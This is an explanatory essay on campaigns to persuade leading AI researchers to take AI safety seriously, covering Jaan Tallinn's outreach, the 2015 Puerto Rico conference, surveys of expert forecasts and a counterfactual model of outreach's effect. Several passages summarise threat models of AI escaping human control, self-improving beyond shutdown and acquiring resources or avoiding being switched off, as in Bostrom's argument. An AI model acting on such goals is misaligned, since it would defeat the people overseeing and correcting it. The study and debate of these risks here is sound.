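# Persuading eminent AI researchers to take up AI safety: what outreach achieved, compared with waiting for AI to advance

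## Why anyone tried to persuade the most eminent researchers

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. One part of it, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. From about 2009, a small number of funders, philosophers and physicists tried to interest leading AI researchers in this work through private conversations, invitation-only conferences (the best known was held in Puerto Rico in 2015), open letters, grants and academic workshops. Several of the most honoured scientists in AI have since become public advocates of AI safety. It is hard to tell how much this outreach contributed, because AI systems became far more capable over the same years, and that progress may have persuaded the scientists by itself.

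The persuaders were worried about existential risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the term for risks "that threaten the survival or development of humanity". With AI it usually means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The blogger Scott Alexander set out the argument in steps, which a LessWrong thread, *SSC discussion no time like the present for AI safety work*, reproduces. He argued that if humanity does not destroy itself, it will eventually build human-level AI. Progress will then continue to AI far above that level, which would be so much more powerful than people that their existence would depend on whether its goals matched theirs. None of these steps has a date, and much of the disagreement over outreach has been about timing.

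Outreach means a deliberate attempt to change a researcher's views or work, whether by conversation, event, book, letter or grant. It is part of field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or standing of a field's researchers. An eminent researcher is a scientist whose prizes, citations, large laboratory or high office affect what colleagues treat as respectable work.

### What AI researchers thought before 2015

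Superhuman AI was not a respectable subject among academics. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, took the prospect seriously from 2006, and wrote on his website that he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" by admitting it. David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, wrote that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Alexander (2015) collected these remarks in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* and described how the dismissals had changed. Around 2007, people told him that only internet cranks believed in the danger. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were concerned, people told him that no real expert agreed with them. Alexander answered with a list of ten living researchers who had taken superhuman AI seriously in print or in public. Not all of them were worried;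 the roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

In a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, attended by the surviving members of the 1956 meeting that founded the field, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when to expect "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person) and how good or bad its long-run effect would be.

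| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The abstract gives the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome as about one in three. That figure depends heavily on the two conference groups, whom Müller and Bostrom knew from events they had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors gave a lower figure, 21%, but it included an 8% chance of existential catastrophe, which would be a strange estimate from people who considered the subject silly.

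The results may be biased because 71 people did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who belonged to the first group, refused because he thought talk of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, 17 of them from the most-cited list, and got three more replies. Two of these came from the most-cited list, and they expected powerful AI sooner than their colleagues did. This is mildly reassuring about bias, but two replies are far too few to support a conclusion.

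Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, interpreted the silence differently. He reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field must take the issue very seriously. Russell was by then a known advocate, so they may have told him what he wanted to hear. If he was right, though, the field was in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that the others reject it. A few public statements can break that kind of silence, whereas people who sincerely disbelieve need evidence to change their minds.

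### What an eminent convert could do

A junior researcher who says that AI might end badly risks their career. When a prize-winner says it, the risk falls for everyone else, and this is the most likely way for a famous name to matter. The people doing the persuading had little else to offer. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford each had about $1 million a year, so nobody could create a field just by funding it.

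Professors also supervise students, who seldom choose a thesis topic that their supervisor finds embarrassing, and some write the field's standard textbooks. Russell's was in use at 1,200 universities when Alexander wrote. A professor persuaded to take AI safety seriously reaches people at the start of their careers, before they have a reputation to protect.

Senior scientists sit on the panels that decide hiring and grants, and those in industry can bargain with companies. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made the sale conditional on Google setting up an AI ethics board. One of them, Shane Legg, had written in his doctoral dissertation about the need to prepare for superintelligent machines.

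Another reason was that journalists and ministers wanted to hear from people who built AI systems. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", and Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, among them Andrew Ng of Baidu and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Physicists and billionaires could not rebut a headline like that, however many of them spoke out.

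Finally, an eminent researcher can work on alignment directly. The field needs technical ideas, and *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce considerably more than their peers. It is less clear that the best researchers of one decade are the best for a new problem, or that someone running a large laboratory has time to work on it.

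### Do stars really control their fields?

Most of these channels assume that eminent scientists steer what others work on. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of that claim in the life sciences. Their title comes from a remark by the physicist Max Planck that new truths win because their opponents die. They started from 12,935 elite researchers and found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. An algorithm that compares articles by topic, ignoring who cites or works with whom, gave them 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who had lived, and estimated, in simplified form,

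$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\left(\beta_1 D_{it} + \beta_2 D_{it} \times \text{Treat}_i + f(\text{age}_{it}) + \delta_t + \gamma_i\right)$$

$y_{it}$ is the number of papers in subfield $i$ in year $t$, excluding the star's own. $D_{it}$ equals 1 after the death (control subfields use the date of the death they are paired with), and $\text{Treat}_i$ marks the subfields that lost a star. The remaining terms control for the subfield's age, the calendar year and anything about the subfield that doesn't change over time. $\beta_2$ is the effect of the death.

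Papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6% ($\beta_2 = 0.082$), while papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Within five years, the outsiders' gain had made up for the collaborators' loss. Most of these outsiders had done little or nothing in the subfield before. Their extra papers were disproportionately important, with output in the most-cited 1% rising by about 38%.

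So stars do keep newcomers out, but apparently by deterring them rather than by rejecting their grants or papers. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a National Institutes of Health funding panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were unwilling to challenge such an eminent scientist. Consistent with this, newcomers' papers rose by 13% after the death of a star with an above-median citation count, and by a statistically negligible 4% after the other deaths. Panels may still matter indirectly, since newcomers did not arrive in greater numbers where the star's collaborators sat on them, but that evidence is correlational and noisy.

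This is indirectly encouraging for the persuaders. The respectability channel comes out stronger than the panel channel. Newcomers published no more in total than before, so the change was in the direction of their work, which is what outreach was trying to influence. The paper also cites earlier studies that found little support for the idea that established scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices do, so a researcher's eminence is no reason to give up on persuading them.

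But the study measures what happens after a star dies, while outreach tries to persuade a living star to change topics. The data do not show that outsiders take up a subject because a famous person endorses it. The closest evidence is the fall in collaborators' papers after a star's death, which suggests that collaborators work on the star's topics partly because the star is there, and might follow if the star moved. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to industrial research or to fields that need expensive equipment, and AI research was about to move into industry and need such equipment.

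### The case for waiting

Even if all the channels work, using them early might have been a mistake. Whenever forecasters have been asked, they have tended to predict human-level AI in about 25 years, and a researcher who had seen several of the predicted dates pass had good grounds to ignore the next forecast. Such a researcher can't test arguments about machines that don't exist, but can test a working system, and AI researchers see working systems before anyone else. So if AI progresses, the evidence will reach all of them without any effort from the persuaders, and if it doesn't, there was no hurry to persuade them.

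Researchers persuaded early may also work on the wrong problems. Ord (2014) calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argues that distant threats are harder to understand in detail, so specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The survey of 2012 and 2013 supports his point. When asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. An eminent researcher who took up safety then had a fair chance of working on the wrong kind of AI.

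Outreach can also do harm. Someone who dismisses an argument in public may then feel bound to defend that position. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted doubts about AI risk into types, drew parallels with other scientific scepticism and proposed ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Some doubters may resent being treated this way. 80,000 Hours accepts that a poor introduction can put people off, and that the most capable people may be the most easily put off. It thinks this is rare, but it may be biased because it recommends field-building as a career, and it admits that people who stay away are hard to survey. It also reports that some critics think safety advocates have sped AI up by drawing attention to its economic potential. Telling ambitious scientists that AI could be the most powerful technology in history can also attract them to building it.

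Ord thought some work should still be done early. The nearsightedness he described affects specific research much more than general-purpose resources such as money, influence and advocates, which people can direct to whatever the problem turns out to be. He thought an hour spent early on building a movement could yield a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to come early, either because other research depends on it or because it gives the subject enough academic credibility to attract the mainstream. These magnitudes are his judgements, and nobody has measured them. On this view, making allies of eminent researchers in 2014 would have mattered more than what they researched that year.

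The disagreement is about how long researchers will have to finish safety work once AI systems are strong enough to alarm the people who build them. If they have thirty years, waiting does little harm, but if they have five, a field that starts from nothing at that point will probably finish too late.

### What would count as success

People on both sides have cited open letters as evidence, and letters are poor evidence. Outreach can succeed at four levels:

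- Attention: the researcher hears the argument out and could restate it fairly.
- Endorsement: the researcher supports it in public, for instance by signing a letter.
- Support for more safety research: the researcher uses a position to help it along, with a grant, a post, a student's thesis or a good word on a committee.
- Redirection: the researcher's own work moves towards AI safety and stays there.

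A signature on an open letter is evidence only that the signer endorses the text. Signing takes a minute, drafters usually word the letter so that many people can accept it, and the signer can go back to the same project afterwards. A signature also does not show that the signer changed their mind. DeepMind's founders signed a Future of Life Institute letter on AI risk, but one of them, Shane Legg, had held his views since his dissertation.

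What matters in the end is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the outreach. A rough formula is

$$\text{Effect} = \sum_i p_i\, t_i\, v_i + S - C$$

For each person $i$ whom outreach reached, $p_i$ is the chance that outreach caused a change, $t_i$ is how many years earlier the change came, and $v_i$ is the value of a year of that person's work. $S$ is the effect on other people, such as students and colleagues. $C$ is the money spent plus the harm from hardening opponents and speeding up AI.

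The term $p$ is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. These answers describe what influenced people, but some of them would have entered the field anyway. The same guide accounts for this better in its discussion of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of its students now work full-time in the field, and if the courses raised each one's chance of joining by only 10 percentage points, BlueDot is responsible for about 100 of those careers, a tenth of the total.

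Suppose ten professors turned to safety after a conference in 2015, and that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would otherwise have persuaded each of them. If there is a one in five chance that the conference persuaded them, $p \times t$ is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 years each, and 14 years for all ten. By 2025 the field had more than a thousand full-time workers, who did that much work in under a week. Even if an eminent person's early year is worth ten ordinary ones, the total is only about seven weeks of the field's work. These inputs are invented, but reasonable changes to them do not much alter the conclusion that the case for courting eminent researchers rests far more on whom they bring with them ($S$) than on their own hours.

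Outreach can also influence someone it fails to persuade at the time. A researcher who heard the argument in 2015 and thought it foolish may, when a new system alarms them eight years later, already know the main objections, which papers to read and whom to call. Progress in AI then changes their mind, but the earlier conversation helps them do so sooner or choose a better problem to work on. In the formula this appears as a small $t$, perhaps months, or as a higher $v$ in every year that follows. A questionnaire at the end of the event would miss this effect, and memoirs would probably exaggerate it, because people like to trace a change of mind back to earlier events. The better test is to compare researchers who were approached early with similar colleagues who weren't, and see who took up safety work first once AI systems improved, and which problems they chose.

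## Jaan Tallinn and the first personal approaches, 2009 to 2014

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main society in the United States. He commissioned a panel of leading researchers to think about the long-term future of AI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including David McAllester and Andrew Ng, who later held very different views on superhuman AI.

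The members worked in three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) thought the resemblance to the 1975 meeting was mostly symbolic. The biologists had a new, fast-moving technique and had recently suspended some of their own work, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

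The long-term group considered the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Members were sceptical of this and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They recommended outreach to reassure the public, in which AI researchers would explain how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But they agreed that someone should study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely it was.

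So at least some eminent researchers had considered the subject and not been convinced. It is hard to know how closely they had examined it, because the interim report states their conclusion without an argument and attributes the worry mainly to futurists and novelists.

About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk, Selman reported that the mood had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. His main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to tell the machine what was in front of it, and until then nothing could. He also pointed to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which had needed far more data and computing power than were available in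 the 1980s, and to commercial interest on a scale new to the field. He did not credit anyone's persuasion, and he added that researchers still had no consensus on what to do. This is one man's impression, not a survey, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and his account supports the view that progress in AI changes researchers' minds.

In early 2014 Horvitz proposed a programme to Stanford University that would reassess AI every five years for a century, and Stanford accepted that June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control in a list of 18 suggested topics and wrote that people's anxieties needed attention even if they were unwarranted. He still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would outweigh the dangers some people had voiced.

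### A programmer lends his name

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer with a background in physics who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. In 2007 he came across an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), predicted that AI smarter than people would end human civilisation within thirty years. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program that collected and ordered them, and he spent most of a year reading them, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science.

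He then emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 they talked for four hours in a café near San Francisco airport. Tallinn looked for flaws in the arguments and found none. Afterwards he gave the Singularity Institute $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He also made an early investment in the London company DeepMind because he was already worried about AI. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that this investment first aroused Tallinn's concern, but that can't be right, since DeepMind did not exist until 2010.

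Tallinn thought his money mattered less than his name. In a 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he said he took Yudkowsky's arguments to people who would want "some brand behind the person who is making the argument". Yudkowsky had no degree or academic post, whereas Tallinn had helped build Skype, which professors were using to call their families. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) recalled taking Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, Cambridge, where colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

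### What he argued, and to whom

Tallinn sometimes opened by asking people whether they could program and whether they had children, and he had a different way to explain the problem for each of the four combinations of answers. With people who didn't program, he used comparisons. Chimpanzees don't decide what happens on Earth because humans are more capable, and AI could put humans in the chimpanzees' place. The argument that had first persuaded Tallinn was recursive self-improvement, the prospect that an AI system good at AI research would improve itself, become better at the research, and keep going until nobody could switch it off.

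Tallinn had answers ready for the usual objections. When a dinner companion said that an AI would need a body to do any harm, he replied that he could do a lot of damage himself from a basement with an internet connection. When people said that machines would have to be conscious first, he replied that nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, but it is still a serious problem for anyone in a room that it has set to minus 30 degrees.

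Tallinn had mixed results with AI researchers. The fullest account is in his 2019 interview with Palladium, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. He said a veteran with forty years in AI tended to give a "cached" response, a dismissal prepared long ago that spared him from thinking about the argument. Researchers in China had no such answers ready and were more willing to think aloud about the long term, although their daily work was intensely practical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said AI researchers had been very dismissive ten years earlier. Older ones still resisted, though more quietly, while able younger ones agreed that there was an alignment problem.

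That seems to conflict with the earlier studies that found little sign that older scientists were slower to accept new theories. But Tallinn was describing people who had spent years defending a position, and age may only have been a rough way to identify them. He was also comparing memories of conversations from different years, and AI had improved a great deal between them.

Tallinn said that several famous sceptics turned out, after an hour's talk, to disagree with him about very little. Such agreement is easy to overrate, because people are polite to visitors, and two people can agree that a danger is real but disagree about whether to work on it this decade. For example, Tallinn reported that Jeff Dean, the head of the research group Google Brain, basically acknowledged the safety problem when they spoke. But Dean did not manage the group closely, and Tallinn had heard that its culture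 discouraged talk of safety and that it employed no safety researchers. In terms of the four levels of success, Tallinn had Dean's attention and perhaps his private agreement, but could point to no support that resulted.

In another conversation, a researcher at DeepMind told Tallinn that humanity had at least 300 years left, because the tools were so slow that he typically waited a week for the result of an experiment. A few years later the researcher no longer believed this. Tallinn told the story to show how faster computers speed up research, but it also suggests that the researcher's experience at work did more to shorten his forecast than anything a visitor said.

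Arguments about facts could not resolve some disagreements. In April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Tallinn recalled a fairly well-known AI researcher telling him not to worry, because humans were a "disposable species". As far as Tallinn could tell, the man accepted that AI might replace humanity, including his own children, and did not mind. Other people's reasons for resisting were easier to understand. Some had jobs that depended on not seeing the problem, some could not imagine a machine competent enough to be dangerous, and some, including good friends of Tallinn's, had built a public reputation on dismissing the danger.

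### Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a book

When Tallinn described his early outreach in 2023, he named only one person he had convinced, Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge when they met in 2011. They shared a taxi in Copenhagen, where Tallinn said he thought himself as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Both men recalled that it mattered who was speaking, but their accounts differ a little. Tallinn said that Price had heard the arguments many times and began to take them seriously only when they came from someone with a reputation for practical work in software. Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, recalled thinking that Tallinn was the first person he had met who took the danger seriously, and being interested in the ideas as well as impressed by Tallinn's commitment.

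Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer who was then Master of Trinity College. Rees already had a keen interest in catastrophic risks from new technology and did not need persuading. When Price arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge in February 2012, some staff of the university's Centre for Science and Policy feared the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Later that year Price, Tallinn and Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with close to $200,000 from Tallinn.

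The centre also studied climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. In 2018 Tallinn called these subjects "gateway drugs", meaning that they would attract academics who found them respectable and who would then stay to work on AI. The risk was that these academics would never move on to AI. By 2026 he was arguing that people worried about extinction should say so plainly, and should not count on progress on related problems to prevent it.

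Price gave a reason to examine ideas that colleagues found embarrassing. He argued that science usually sorts good fringe ideas from bad ones eventually, but that with an extreme risk the delay could be very harmful. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepted that far more fringe proposals fail than succeed, so the principle can justify investigating a danger but can't establish whether it is real.

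He applied the same reasoning to cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release heat at ordinary temperatures, which most physicists consider debunked. In 2019 several major laboratories announced mainly negative results from a cold fusion programme that Google had funded. Even so, according to Price, other laboratories could now advertise that they worked on the subject, and public grants followed. This is good evidence that a respected name can make a topic respectable, though it is slightly alarming that this happened when the experiments had found little.

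In 2014 Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several others. Tallinn said that Tegmark was "already very primed" for the arguments, so he had not needed to convert him. Price, Rees and Tegmark, the three best-known people who joined Tallinn in the Cambridge centre and the institute, had academic standing in other subjects, but none was then an AI researcher. They could lend a university's name to an invitation, but they could not tell a machine learning professor anything new about the field. The exception among early allies was Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who became an adviser to the Cambridge centre.

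Also in 2014, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which gave the persuaders a single book that made the whole case. Until then, anyone who wanted the full argument had to go to Yudkowsky's posts, which Tallinn had needed his own software to read. Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. His best-known example is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

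Advocates could now give a busy scientist one book by an Oxford professor, Nick Bostrom, and critics could say which step in its argument was wrong. For example, in an interview published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre, explained how an AI might reach a harmless goal by harmful means and referred his interviewer to Bostrom for the full argument. The book could do little to persuade researchers who wanted to see the problem in a working system, because it described machines that nobody had built.

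### Buying a voice at DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn also reached researchers by investing in their companies. DeepMind's founders had already dealt with people who feared AI. In 2010, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced them to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Tallinn got to know one of the founders, Demis Hassabis, after walking up to him at a conference in about 2011. Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, and Tallinn became a director.

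Tallinn did not need to persuade DeepMind's founders that AI was dangerous. Shane Legg already thought so, and Hassabis had his own plan. As Tallinn described it in 2026, DeepMind would build a comfortable lead over its rivals, then stop and use that lead to make AI safe. Tallinn may have influenced how the founders acted on their concern, but it is hard to find evidence of this from outside. In 2019 Tallinn, by then a former director of the company, called its safety staff very competent but said DeepMind had "tacked" safety on later.

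Tallinn presented himself to founders as an investor with no boss. Venture capitalists manage other people's money and must seek a return, but he was investing his own and could give up a profit to do good. If founders were uneasy about a military contract, for example, he would side with them. This could strengthen the position of founders who already wanted to be careful, but it gave him no way to restrain those who didn't.

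Tallinn made a much larger commitment to Anthropic. He had met its co-founder Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute and kept in touch while Amodei was at OpenAI. When Amodei left to start a company with more emphasis on safety, Tallinn contacted him at once and went on to lead a $124 million funding round, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He wanted someone he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He declined a seat himself because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute.

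The obvious objection to Tallinn's investments is that he was funding what he feared. Money buys researchers and computers, a well-known backer attracts others, and each new company adds to the competition. Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". He defended his investments by saying that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He repeated this defence on Manifold in 2024, adding that he tried not to speed companies up and was always a small investor.

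Whether this works depends on who else wanted to invest. If a company has fixed the sum it wants to raise and has more willing investors than it needs, each dollar from Tallinn replaces a dollar from someone else and the company grows no faster. If the round is hard to fill, his dollar adds to the total. So displacement works best at companies that do not need his money, and they have the least reason to listen to a holder of 1%. The claim to be a small investor also fits DeepMind better than Anthropic, where he led the round and may have encouraged others to join.

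Displacement does not resolve the worry about proliferation either. Tallinn says that Hassabis's plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and others existed, because researchers and ideas moved between them and nobody could hold a long lead. By that reasoning, his investment in Anthropic helped defeat the safety plan of the company he had backed earlier, although OpenAI had probably done most of the damage to it by then. In Tallinn's favour, Amodei might well have found the money elsewhere, and Anthropic would then have had an early investor who cared less about safety.

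In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed." By then he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private avoided any public step to address their concerns. He still thought Anthropic was much more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work.

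His interview with The Cognitive Revolution that month shows why Anthropic's better safety culture did not comfort him. He put the risk of a disaster that ended all life at between 1% and 50% for every tenfold increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, and took 7% as a middle figure. He thought differences between companies were secondary to that risk. He also said that five or six more such increases would leave humanity more likely dead than not, but at 7% each, the total risk would be only about one in three. The range is his personal judgement, but even a 1% risk per increase explains why he no longer thought it enough to have careful people in charge.

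Tallinn was no more hopeful about his influence by 2026. Anthropic had recently held back the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and he called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies would not regulate themselves. He had played no direct part in the decision. He told Manifold that each shareholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and he did not think he could make any AI company do something it didn't want to do. He also warned that the head of an AI company may admit the danger without believing in it, because talented researchers are more willing to work for someone who takes the risk seriously. Still, he believed that many of these leaders meant what they said.

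Tallinn was more satisfied with the effort to make the subject respectable. As early as 2018 he said that people could discuss AI safety in public without being ostracised, although polite conversation about AI's dangers still went no further than unemployment. But he had come to doubt whether the research that followed was always beneficial, because many of the safety community's technical results had helped companies build stronger AI.

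His strategy no longer involved researchers. At first he had funded a few small groups and tried to get people in universities to listen, and later he talked to legislators. That had achieved little with the current US administration, so he now hoped to build enough public demand for rules that politicians would act. He valued demonstrations of what AI could do as a way to build that demand. He thought OpenClaw, an AI agent that the public could run themselves, was probably good for the world despite its dangers, because most of those dangers would exist anyway and people could now see them. On the day of the interview, people outside the United States had been contacting him to ask about Mythos.

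## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, its open letter and its grants

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found the year before, organised the meeting. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gave the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) was franker, saying that the goal had been to draw attention to the problems that advanced AI might bring and to "galvanize the world's talent to solve them". Tallinn paid for the whole event. The institute spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, most of it on this one.

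Until then, advocates of AI safety had mostly spoken to AI researchers one at a time. These private conversations could change a researcher's mind without revealing what other researchers thought. If Russell was right that many senior researchers were quietly worried, bringing them together was the quickest way for them to learn that others shared their concerns.

### Guests, rules and programme

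Nine of the conference's eleven scientific organisers worked in AI. They included Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, DeepMind's three founders, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Invitees could see that leading figures in the field backed the conference, which made the invitation much harder to dismiss than a letter from a physicist and a Skype engineer would have been.

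The conference booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 75 biographies. The most eminent AI researchers in it are:

- Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI and one of the founders of machine learning
- Tom Mitchell, who had founded Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department
- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards
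- Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- Tomaso Poggio, who directed a centre for the study of brains and machines
- Ilya Sutskever of Google, who had taken his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton

The booklet does not list Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. It also leaves out Norvig and Horvitz, although both were organisers. About twenty of the 75 people listed worked for, or had founded, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the centres in Oxford and Cambridge. The rest included economists, lawyers, investors and Google's general counsel.

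The organisers wanted people to speak candidly, so they invited no journalists and promised that nobody would share a guest's talk or remarks without permission. A reporter might have published a professor's speculation about superintelligence under a picture of a killer robot. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press, and even afterwards they would not give the magazine a complete list of guests. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check what anyone said, and most accounts of the meeting come from its organisers.

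The programme had five three-hour sessions. On Saturday morning, four speakers introduced law, economics, the route to human-level AI and the long-term future. The afternoon session was about jobs and growth. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked people to leave the questions of what such an AI would do, and whether it would have goals, until that afternoon's session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Selman spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on the panel. Monday's session returned to law and ethics.

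A machine learning professor could therefore spend a day and a half in San Juan on respectable subjects before the discussion turned to superintelligence. The presence of economists and lawyers also gave sceptics a reason to come. Guests had two free hours on the beach after each lunch, when they could ask strangers questions they wouldn't ask during a session.

### A letter almost anyone could sign

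The guests helped draft a statement of research priorities, which became the basis for an open letter. AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They thought research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could pursue concrete directions immediately. The clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" was the closest they came to mentioning alignment.

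The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level AI, and its most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls". Signers did not promise to do the research, fund it, publish its results or slow anything down. Someone who thought superhuman AI was centuries away could sign out of concern for the safety of self-driving cars. The earliest signers include LeCun, whom journalists had been quoting as a sceptic, and Hinton and Bengio, who turned to AI safety years later. None of the three appears in the conference booklet.

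The letter was still useful. Andrew Davison, the Imperial College professor who had once worried about going out on a limb, could now sign alongside the president of AAAI. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. By the end of the year the total was over 8,600. A letter that predicted catastrophe would have told readers more about each signer's beliefs, but far fewer people would have signed it, and the number of signers may matter more for getting researchers to discuss the risks openly.

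The more substantial text was the statement of priorities itself, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published under the same title as the letter. It gave sceptics something technical to support. It begins with unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then divides the engineering of reliable AI into four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?")
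- Validity: making sure that a system with those properties doesn't behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating it
- Control: keeping people able to correct it once it is running

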